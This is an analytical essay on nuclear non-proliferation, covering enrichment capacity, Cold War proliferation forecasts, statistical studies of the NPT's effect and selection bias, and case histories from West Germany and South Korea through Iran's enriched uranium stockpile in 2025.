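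A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 4 percent enriched fuel a year. Making that fuel takes around 105,000 separative work units (SWU), 20 times the work needed to make one bomb from natural uranium. If the plant that supplied this one reactor switched to bomb material, starting from fuel it had already enriched, it could do the separative work for one weapon in about five days. A commercial enrichment plant is therefore much more capable of making bomb material than a secret plant of the size Kemp describes. The commercial plant is civil because inspectors watch it and its owner wants to sell fuel.

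The IAEA treats uranium enriched above 20 percent as directly usable in a weapon. That boundary is useful for inspectors but does not mark a large technical step, because a plant that reaches it has already done over 90 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent enrichment.

Reactors are easier to separate from weapons than enrichment plants are. A state that imports its fuel has no enrichment plant to misuse. Its reactor produces plutonium, typically more than 200 kilograms a year if the reactor is large, but the state cannot use it in weapons without a reprocessing plant. Most countries with nuclear power have neither kind of plant. Safeguards work best in these countries, because inspectors can count fuel assemblies and a state that diverted spent fuel would still have the difficult task of extracting the plutonium.

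In 1946, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the dangerous nuclear plants, because it regarded civil and military nuclear work as largely the same industry and doubted that inspection could keep them apart. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a version of the plan, and the NPT later left these plants under national control.

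Civil programmes have nevertheless led to weapons less often than the committee feared. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that the reasons are political. A power programme gives a state more technical ability, but it also attracts attention that makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover. A country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. The threat of sanctions is weaker against a state that makes its own fuel, and such a state also has the shortest route to a bomb.

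## How far weapons spread: forecasts and statistical studies

Around 1960, many experts expected civil nuclear technology to lead to bombs in almost every country that acquired it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Robichaud quotes Healey in Asterisk and cites a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, who found that most studies from 1949 to 1964 treated further spread as inevitable. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, and about two dozen others keep some ability to build them. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) often cite the gap between these forecasts and the outcome as evidence that the treaty worked.

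### Kennedy's warning and the estimates behind it

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He went on to speak of 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s. There were actually six in 1970, because China and Israel had joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. There were still six in 1975, or seven counting India, which set off a nuclear explosion in 1974.

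The president's figures came from a secret memorandum that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had given him a month earlier, according to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004). McNamara thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, and that many others could follow as costs fell to between a half and a fifth of their level at the time. His table of individual countries was less alarming, rating the motivation of ten of them, including Canada, Italy and Japan, as low or very low. The larger forecast depended more on whether states could afford the bomb than on their apparent motivation.

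American intelligence agencies made a calmer forecast that June. In the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), they judged that eight more countries had the resources to build and deliver nuclear weapons within a decade, but concluded that "there will not be widespread proliferation" in that time. Lavoy, who had only a censored copy, presumed these were the eight countries McNamara had named. The fuller copy the CIA released in 2026 lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

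| Country | Time from decision to first test | What the agencies expected in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | programme under way | a test in 1964 or later | tested in October 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 years | would probably try to build a weapon | probably had weapons by 1967 |
| India | 4–5 years | would get close but probably not build one | tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | uncertain | no weapons |
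| Canada | 1–2 years | unlikely to build one | no weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | peaceful work for the next few years | no weapons |
| Italy | 5–6 years | highly unlikely to build one | no weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | unlikely to start within ten years | no weapons |

The agencies correctly predicted that few states would get the bomb by 1973, and they identified the two that did. Their eight candidates did not include South Africa, Pakistan or North Korea, which all acquired weapons later.

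Later estimates varied in accuracy. In 1964, after China's test, the agencies named India as the only new state likely to build the bomb and put the odds at better than even, according to the Wilson Center. They also thought Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build one, a judgment the National Security Archive (2012) calls a mistake. In 1966 they underestimated South Africa's ability to build weapons without substantial outside help. A year after India's 1974 explosion, the CIA listed ten potential nuclear powers, as Robichaud notes in Asterisk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build weapons.

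### Why a failed forecast is weak evidence

The number of nuclear states the rules prevented depends on how many there would have been without them. There are nine today, so the rules prevented 16 if there would have been 25, or two if there would have been 11. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people who credit the treaty often use forecasts from the 1960s.

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, so their failed predictions are weak evidence that the NPT worked. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953 and could not have one before 1950. The first Soviet test came later that year. The CIA's list of ten countries was far too long, although the NPT had been in force for five years when the agency drew it up. The official estimates of 1963 to 1966 came closer, even though no such treaty yet existed. If the treaty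 were the main reason the forecasts failed, one would expect the estimates made before it to be further off than the list made after it.

Kennedy also qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful" because he was defending the test-ban talks. Such a warning can turn out wrong because governments act on it or because the danger was never that great, and the final number of nuclear states would be the same in both cases.

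The CIA estimate gives some reason to think the danger was smaller than Kennedy feared. Most candidates were already holding back before either the Partial Test Ban Treaty or the NPT existed, which the analysts put down to opposition at home or abroad, cost and the lack of a strong motive. A minimal programme making one or two bombs a year would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, but a force that could threaten a major power would cost far more. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two thirds of it for military purposes.

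The analysts thought an agreement against spreading weapons would discourage even some states that refused to sign it, and that a comprehensive test ban would seriously limit what its non-nuclear members could develop. They also warned that many countries would soon be so close to building a bomb that the number of nuclear states could rise quickly if the existing restraints failed. The treaty may therefore have mattered more for keeping those restraints in place later than for changing governments' plans in 1968.

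The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American government, reviewed the spread of nuclear weapons in 1985. According to Lavoy, it concluded mainly that developing countries' incentives to seek the bomb "have not been as strong as once thought", but also that the costs of seeking one had risen over the previous decade. Only the second finding suggests that the non-proliferation regime helped limit the spread.

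In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts have maintained a biased reading of proliferation history since the 1960s. If he is right, that is another reason not to treat their forecasts as estimates of how far weapons would have spread without the treaty.

### How many states tried

The number of governments that considered the bomb is a better starting point. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries known to have at least explored a weapons programme, of which 17 started one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear states and South Africa. Fourteen states therefore explored the bomb without starting a programme, and another seven started one but never acquired a weapon.

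These totals depend on judgement, because governments keep weapons programmes secret and the early steps can look just like civil research. A second summary of the same paper, on the website of another institute involved in publishing it, gives 16 programmes instead of 17 (Bleek). The political scientists Jo and Gartzke, who built an earlier dataset, explain in their codebook that they recorded no weapons programme for Australia or Egypt. They treated Australia's work in the 1950s as part of a British project and judged that Egypt's ambitions never became a programme. Another researcher could reasonably count Egypt, since its president threatened to build the bomb and asked the Soviet Union and China for one.

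Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, found that researchers seldom check whether their results hold for different start and end dates. They also criticised statistical studies for overlooking prestige and bureaucratic influence, which are hard to measure. McNamara's forecast had a similar weakness, because a government's intentions are much harder to determine than the number of reactors it has.

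### What the first statistical studies found

Researchers usually arrange the data in country-years, with one row for each country in each year. They then estimate which features of a country go with a higher chance of seeking or getting the bomb. In a common type of model, the yearly risk is

*h* = *h*₀ × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

where *h*₀ is a baseline risk, each *x* is a feature of the country, and each *b* is a number estimated from the data. If the *b* for having a long-standing military rival were 0.7, a country with such a rival would face about twice the risk of one without, since e^0.7 ≈ 2.

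Sonali Singh and Christopher Way used a model of this type in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), which covered 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They found a higher risk in countries with lasting rivalries or frequent military disputes, and a lower risk in countries that were protected by a great power or traded heavily. These results fit the common view that states build bombs because they feel threatened, but do not prove it, because a government already seeking the bomb may also provoke disputes or cut its trade in expectation of sanctions.

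Jo and Gartzke's 2007 article treated having a weapons programme and having weapons as separate outcomes. Security threats and technical ability both made a programme more likely. NPT members were less likely than other states to start one, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. This is roughly what one would expect if states that already did not intend to build weapons were more likely to join, and joining did not change any state's intentions.

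### The selection problem

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 want nuclear weapons and 80 do not. A treaty bans the weapons but has no effect on which states build them. The 80 join because they lose nothing by joining, and the 20 stay out. Ten of the 20 later build a bomb. Half of the non-members now have nuclear weapons and none of the members do, so the treaty looks completely effective, even though the same ten states would have built bombs without it.

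Comparing only states in similar situations may not help. Suppose that 40 of the 100 states have a dangerous neighbour. These are the 20 that want the bomb and another 20 that have decided to rely on other defences. An analyst can see which states have dangerous neighbours but not which have made that decision. Among these 40, ten of the 20 non-members have the bomb and none of the 20 members do, so the treaty still seems to reduce the rate from 50 percent to zero.

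The analyst would see the same numbers if all 40 threatened states wanted the bomb, but allies pushed 20 of them into the treaty and inspections then kept those 20 from building it. In this second case the treaty would have prevented about ten bombs, but the analyst couldn't distinguish the two cases from these numbers alone.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes real NPT members in similar terms. Some never wanted the bomb, and others wanted it but joined under pressure. In some countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it, but found that leaving would reveal its plans. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind a member is, because governments that want the bomb have good reason to behave like those that don't. Members whose government changed are especially useful to researchers, because the leaders who wanted the bomb were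 not the ones who chose to join.

Researchers cannot assign treaty membership by lottery or rerun history without the NPT, so they have to find other ways to make the comparison fair.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's correction

By 2016 researchers had tested the treaty's effect in 13 statistical studies. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address selection directly.

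They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT. They then used this estimate and other characteristics to match country-years inside the treaty with similar country-years outside it. If two countries seemed equally likely to join, but only one did, a difference in their later behaviour is better evidence of the treaty's effect. They then ran a regression on the matched cases. The estimated probability that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

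These percentages are probably the chance that a programme is under way in a given year, so a single long programme contributes many country-years to the result. If they were the chance of starting a new programme, 50 non-members would start more than three a year between them, while Bleek counts only 17 in the whole nuclear age.

The correction works only for differences that Fuhrmann and Lupu could measure. Suppose that the treaty had no effect and that a hidden wish for the bomb explained the whole gap. If *p* is the yearly chance that a state with this wish pursues the bomb, and states without the wish never do, then

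share of non-members with the wish × *p* = 6.65 percent,

share of members with the wish × *p* = 1.14 percent.

Dividing the first line by the second shows that the wish for the bomb would have to be 5.8 times as common among the matched non-members as among members, for example 35 percent against 6 percent. If some states without that wish also pursued the bomb, the difference would have to be even larger.

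Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also showed that matched states would have to differ quite a lot on a missing factor to reverse the result. Such a large difference would be surprising for most factors, but less so for the wish to have nuclear weapons, because states that join the treaty promise to do without them. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but says the question may be impossible to settle with this kind of data. The result makes a treaty effect more likely than the raw comparison does, but the figure of 5.8 should not be read as the size of that effect.

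A treaty may be useful even if it only separates states that want the bomb from those that don't. Kaplow (2015) argues that when several agreements each reveal something about a government's preferences, together they can reduce other governments' uncertainty about those preferences. A state that learns its neighbour has no interest in the bomb has less reason to build one. The benefit would also reach states outside the treaty, so comparing members with non-members would miss part of it.

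Members also seem to respond to each other's behaviour. *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (Kaplow, 2022) used data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to seek the bomb when there had been more violations of the rules recently. Kaplow suggests that states comply only as long as they expect others to. Alternatively, the same crises or technical advances may have tempted several governments at once.

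### Security guarantees and sanctions

Researchers have also tried to measure parts of the non-proliferation regime other than the NPT. In 2014 Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber studied states that a nuclear power had promised to defend. In their introduction to a set of articles that included this one, Gartzke and Kroenig report that the study supports the view that such guarantees reduce a country's incentive to build its own weapons.

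Selection could bias this result in either direction. Great powers often protect the countries most exposed to attack, which have the strongest reasons to want a bomb. If protected countries still build fewer bombs, the true effect of protection may be larger than it looks. But a government that accepts foreign protection may already have decided that it does not need nuclear weapons, so the true effect may also be smaller. The result also does not show whether guarantees work by reassuring a country or through the ally's threat to abandon it if it builds the bomb.

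Nicholas Miller examined sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a list of American sanctions. He argues that the record of sanctions looks poor because it leaves out the governments they deterred. A government that depends on American trade or protection, and expects to lose it if it pursues nuclear weapons, never starts a programme and so is never sanctioned. The governments that are sanctioned already have programmes, which they seldom give up.

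Suppose that 30 governments would like the bomb and 25 of them depend heavily on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deters all 25, only the other five start programmes. The United States sanctions those five, and none gives in. The observed success rate of sanctions is then zero out of five, although the threat of them deterred 25 of the 30 governments. Selection makes sanctions look less effective than they are in this case, whereas in the NPT example it made a useless treaty look effective.

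Miller tested the idea by comparing states' behaviour before and after the late 1970s, when American law made the threat of sanctions more credible. After the change, states that depended on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes, and most of the states that still started them were isolated from it. This supports the argument, but exporters also tightened their controls and many countries joined the NPT in the same decade. Many dependent states also had American protection, so it is hard to separate the effect of threatened trade losses from the reassurance of having an ally.

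### The dispute over civil nuclear aid

The NPT promises its members access to civil nuclear technology, which could undermine the treaty's main purpose if that technology makes weapons easier to build. For *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements. He found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

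Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined projects in the technical assistance programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1972. They found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The finding is technically plausible because fuel-cycle work is close to making bomb material. It is also awkward for the regime because the IAEA both inspects civil plants and helps countries acquire nuclear skills.

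Neither result shows that aid causes weapons programmes. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help first, so that desire could explain both the aid and the weapons programme. Technical ability could also explain both, because richer and more capable states sign more agreements and find it easier to build weapons. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, raised this second objection to a related 2009 study by Matthew Kroenig, which had linked nuclear aid to getting the bomb. When they used fuller measures of state capacity, his result no longer held.

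Miller studied nuclear energy programmes rather than aid, and found that states with such programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He attributes this to the risk of detection and sanctions. His finding does not directly contradict the studies of aid, because a country can sign dozens of agreements on research and training without ever building a power reactor, and one that buys reactors and fuel from abroad may learn little about enrichment. The lack of a significant difference can also mean that the data contain too few weapons programmes to reveal a modest effect.

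If aid does add to the risk, the NPT's effect is harder to estimate, because membership would reduce proliferation through promises and inspections but increase it through easier access to technology. Comparing members and non-members that received the same amount of aid would leave out that increase and make the treaty look more helpful than it is overall.

### What so few cases do to the estimates

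Large datasets can give a false impression of how much evidence there is. Observing 150 states for 50 years each would give 7,500 country-years, but Bleek's 17 programme starts would fill only 17 of them. A model that always predicted "no new programme this year" would be right 99.8 percent of the time but would never warn of a new programme.

Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested many of the factors earlier researchers had proposed. Only a minority strongly explained which states had sought or acquired weapons, and even fewer improved predictions. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, welcomed the article and said other specialists had reached similar conclusions. Researchers can adjust a model until it closely fits past cases, so a fairer test is whether it can predict cases they left out when building it.

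Acquisitions are rarer still, with only four states getting the bomb after the NPT took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside the treaty when they did. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and first tested in 2006, but American intelligence agencies thought in the 1990s that it might already have one or two bombs. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, but whether that is true depends on when North Korea built its first bomb.

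A rough calculation shows how much depends on this one case. Suppose that since 1970 there have been 8,000 country-years inside the treaty and 1,000 outside it. If North Korea counts as a member, the rates are

outside: 3 / 1,000 = 0.3 percent a year,

inside: 1 / 8,000 = 0.0125 percent a year,

so acquisition was 24 times as common outside the treaty. If North Korea counts as a non-member, the rate inside is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Even with the first choice, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to more than 1,200. The direction of the difference is fairly clear, but its size is almost unknown, and the calculation does nothing to correct for selection.

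Researchers can get more cases by studying weapons programmes instead of finished weapons, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did, but programmes are harder to define and date than test explosions. Researchers can also use data from more decades, but then they usually have to assume that each cause mattered as much in 1950 as in 2000.

Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the assumption that the causes of proliferation stay the same over time. He built statistical models from data for one period at a time, moved the period forward through the nuclear age, and checked how well each model predicted the other years. The results suggest that the causes have changed, so a single estimate for the whole nuclear age may average over effects that differ greatly between decades. Most states that tried to get the bomb did so early, when nuclear technology was harder to obtain and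 the regime was new or did not yet exist. Their history is therefore a poor guide to what a government would do now if it thought the NPT was failing.

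## States that gave up the bomb and states that built it

Statistical studies can estimate how often certain kinds of state seek nuclear weapons, but they rarely show why a particular government stopped. Historians look for the reasons in diplomatic cables, accounts by defectors and former officials, and, in a few countries, the findings of inspectors who arrived afterwards. Some governments stopped early, as Sweden did before it had any bomb material, while South Africa gave up finished weapons.

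### Allies under American pressure

West Germany had strong industry and faced Soviet forces across its eastern border. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, which left open making them elsewhere. In April 1958 his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, secretly agreed with his French and Italian counterparts to pay jointly for an enrichment plant in France. Charles de Gaulle returned to power that June and cancelled the arrangement. West Germany never set up a weapons programme of its own.

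More than 200,000 American soldiers defended West Germany, which gave Washington great influence over it. The United States offered it a voice in NATO's nuclear planning and pressed it to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Strauss and the retired Adenauer attacked the treaty. Willy Brandt signed it in November 1969, about five weeks after becoming chancellor, partly because he wanted better relations with the Soviet Union. American protection reduced the need for a German bomb, and American opposition made building one riskier. It is hard to say which mattered more, but the change of chancellor best explains the timing.

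South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers in 1971. President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow and leave his country to face North Korea alone. His officials negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant and with Canada for a research reactor. In early 1975 American diplomats thought South Korea could have a small nuclear force within ten years, though it had not yet separated any plutonium.

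South Korea ratified the NPT that April, but Park still wanted the French plant. American officials warned him that buying it would endanger the alliance and the loans for South Korea's next power reactor. He cancelled the purchase in January 1976, within weeks of the bluntest warning. The cables and the timing make this one of the clearest cases of an ally giving way to pressure.

Park still wanted a bomb despite the pressure, and he kept related research going. His government's interest revived in 1977, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. An assassin killed Park that October, and Park's successor closed down what remained of the programme.

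Taiwan started work on a bomb in the late 1960s, after China's first test. Canada supplied a research reactor, and Taiwanese scientists built a small laboratory to extract plutonium. Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, but secret work later resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant and deputy director of the institute running the program, fled to the United States. Chiang, who had become president in 1978, died a few days later. American officials confronted the new president, Lee Teng-hui, and Taiwan shut down the reactor. Taiwan had been within a year or two of being able to build a bomb, according to later estimates.

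Taiwan had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but the decisive evidence of its nuclear weapons program came from a spy. The United States could act on that evidence because Taiwan relied on American weapons and reactor fuel and had little support from other countries.

### Sweden's domestic choice

Sweden belonged to no alliance, so no ally could threaten to withdraw its protection. Military scientists began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander called for Sweden to acquire them. The government built reactors that used natural uranium and heavy water, which would have let it make plutonium without foreign fuel. By the late 1950s Swedish scientists understood bomb design well but had almost no plutonium.

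Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build a bomb. The party's women's federation and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed it, while Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first sympathetic. To avoid splitting the party, Erlander postponed the decision and allowed research described as protection against nuclear attack. The delay gave opponents time to organise. By the mid-1960s many officers had also lost interest, because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

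Party records and public debate support a domestic explanation for Sweden's decision to give up the bomb, but the United States also had some influence. It sold Sweden enriched reactor fuel on condition that it be used only for peaceful purposes, which made the heavy-water route less attractive. Under a secret 1960 policy, the United States also envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack. Swedish leaders had reason to expect some help even without a treaty, so Sweden is not a pure case of a state that gave up the bomb without protection.

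### Dismantlement in South Africa and Libya

South Africa began its weapons programme in the 1970s, as its white minority government became more isolated and Cuban troops arrived in Angola. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari. Pressure from Moscow, Washington and Paris stopped the planned test, but the programme continued. The United States also withheld reactor fuel, but South Africa had developed its own enrichment process. By 1989 it had six complete weapons and was working on a seventh.

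F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered an end to the programme. Workers took the weapons apart, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the arsenal only in March 1993. Inspectors then checked the production records and confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the weapons.

De Klerk said the danger had passed because Cuba had agreed to leave Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. He also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Critics suspect that he did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. The timing fits all these motives, because de Klerk was preparing to negotiate the end of white rule just as the threat abroad receded. Sanctions may have contributed by making isolation costly, but a decade of denying South Africa nuclear technology had failed to stop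 it from building the bomb.

Libya made much less progress. It ratified the NPT in 1975 while its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was trying to buy a bomb. From the late 1990s it bought centrifuges and a weapon design from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. By 2003 it had crates of parts but had not enriched any uranium. Libyan officials approached Britain that March, just before the invasion of Iraq, and in December Gaddafi announced that he would give up the programme.

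The Bush administration credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme. American diplomats who had dealt with Libya earlier pointed out that it had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when it wanted relief from sanctions. The interception of centrifuge parts on the BBC China in October 2003 made the nuclear programme impossible to deny. Sanctions best explain why Libya wanted a deal, while the war and the interception probably affected when it made one and how much it gave up. Poor management mattered too, since Gaddafi was giving up equipment his engineers could hardly use.

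In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that Libya had been tricked into disarming. NATO acted because of Gaddafi's attacks on his own people, but other governments could conclude that a promise of better relations might not last if circumstances changed.

### Four states the regime did not stop

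Israel acquired the bomb before the NPT existed. France agreed in 1957 to help it build a reactor and an underground reprocessing plant at Dimona, without international inspections. The United States identified the reactor in 1960 and tried to restrain Israel through visits by American scientists. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that American support could suffer if the visits did not provide reliable information. Israel allowed short guided tours and hid the reprocessing plant, and the visitors reported no evidence of a weapons programme.

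In 1968 American officials tried to make the sale of Phantom fighter aircraft conditional on Israel's joining the NPT, but President Johnson approved the sale without that condition. The next year President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign, and Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. The United States could have put great pressure on Israel but gave other interests priority. By then Israel probably already had the bomb, so even strong pressure would have had to reverse the programme rather than prevent it.

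India was free to build a bomb because it had not joined the NPT. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Indian officials asked the nuclear powers for a security guarantee in the mid-1960s but did not get one they considered credible. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test again until 1998, although Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi ordered work on usable weapons in the late 1980s.

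In December 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a test at Pokhran, and the Clinton administration persuaded India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, not to go ahead. The NPT had become permanent that May, and negotiators were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Indian supporters of testing feared that their country would soon lose the chance. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which had long called for nuclear weapons, came to power in March 1998. Indian engineers worked largely at night to avoid detection by satellites, and the government tested on 11 and 13 May.

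A ban can encourage a state to test before the rules tighten. But India's fear of China and its governing party's wish for great-power status were older than the CTBT. India tested even though it knew that American law would automatically impose sanctions. The United States lifted most of the sanctions within a few years.

Pakistan sought the bomb because of India. Robichaud recalls in Asterisk that Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had once said Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get it. Bhutto started the programme in January 1972, weeks after India defeated Pakistan and helped Bangladesh become independent. Export controls blocked the French reprocessing plant but not Khan's purchases of centrifuge parts.

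The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of the country's enrichment work. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Congress allowed aid to resume in 1981, with $3.2 billion over six years. From 1985 the president had to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, and Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1990, the year after Soviet troops left. By the time sanctions returned, Pakistan could already build a weapon. In May 1998 President Clinton offered aid if Pakistan did not respond to India's nuclear tests with its own, but Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif ordered tests within weeks.

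North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT, announced its departure and tested a bomb. It joined in December 1985 but did not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin inspections until 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but their samples contained plutonium of several different ages, which meant it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

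Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. Inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The agreement held back the plutonium programme for eight years, but North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from Khan. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming that the notice of withdrawal it gave in 1993 still counted.

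Inspectors had caught North Korea cheating even though they had very little material to examine, but other governments could not agree on a response. The UN Security Council took no action when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, and feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb. The United States had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. The Agreed Framework gave both sides time to settle the dispute, but neither used it, and each accused the other of breaking its promises first. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions.

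### Osirak and the use of force

Governments have also tried to stop weapons programmes by bombing them. In the 1970s France sold Iraq a large research reactor, Osirak. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Israel argued that Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs.

Supporters of the attack point out that it closed the plutonium route and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Critics reply that French technicians and inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium unnoticed. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and started one in response. The new programme enriched uranium in secret, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands.

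The evidence that Iraq's effort grew after the attack is strong, but it does not prove that the attack brought a bomb closer. Saddam Hussein already wanted nuclear weapons and might have started a secret programme anyway. A larger effort could also take longer if it used a harder method. The attack certainly moved the work out of inspectors' sight. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the intrusive inspections that followed ended the programme.

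In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. As far as outsiders know, Syria did not rebuild it. The country had fewer scientists and less money than Iraq, and a civil war began there in 2011. A single strike may be enough to stop a programme that depends on one foreign-built plant, but it is less likely to stop a state that can make its own equipment.

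### Iran from the 2015 agreement to the attacks of 2025

Iran could make its own equipment. It joined the NPT in 1970, and its secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, as Newsday notes, while Iran insists its work has always been peaceful. Robichaud thinks Iran might already have succeeded if it had patiently built up its civil technology instead of starting weapons work too early.

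In July 2015, after years of sanctions, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years, it would enrich uranium with only 5,060 older centrifuges. It also accepted the Additional Protocol and closer monitoring of its centrifuge production. In return, other governments lifted many sanctions. American officials estimated that these limits increased Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

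Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching to 60 percent, shortly after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

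By 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That was nearly 50 times the limit that the 2015 agreement would still have imposed. The total included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. If Iran enriches that material further, it is enough for ten weapons, at about 43 kilograms per weapon.

The order of events is good evidence that the agreement was working and that its collapse made the stockpile possible. It does not show that Iran had given up the idea of a bomb. Some of the limits on centrifuges would have expired by 2026, and Iran kept the skill to expand its program again. Its leaders also chose to enrich uranium far beyond what any power reactor needs. In EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), the European Union said there was "no credible civilian justification" for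 so much highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not cooperated fully since 2019 with questions about undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, but Israel's attack made that impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

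### Iran's uranium and inspections since the attacks

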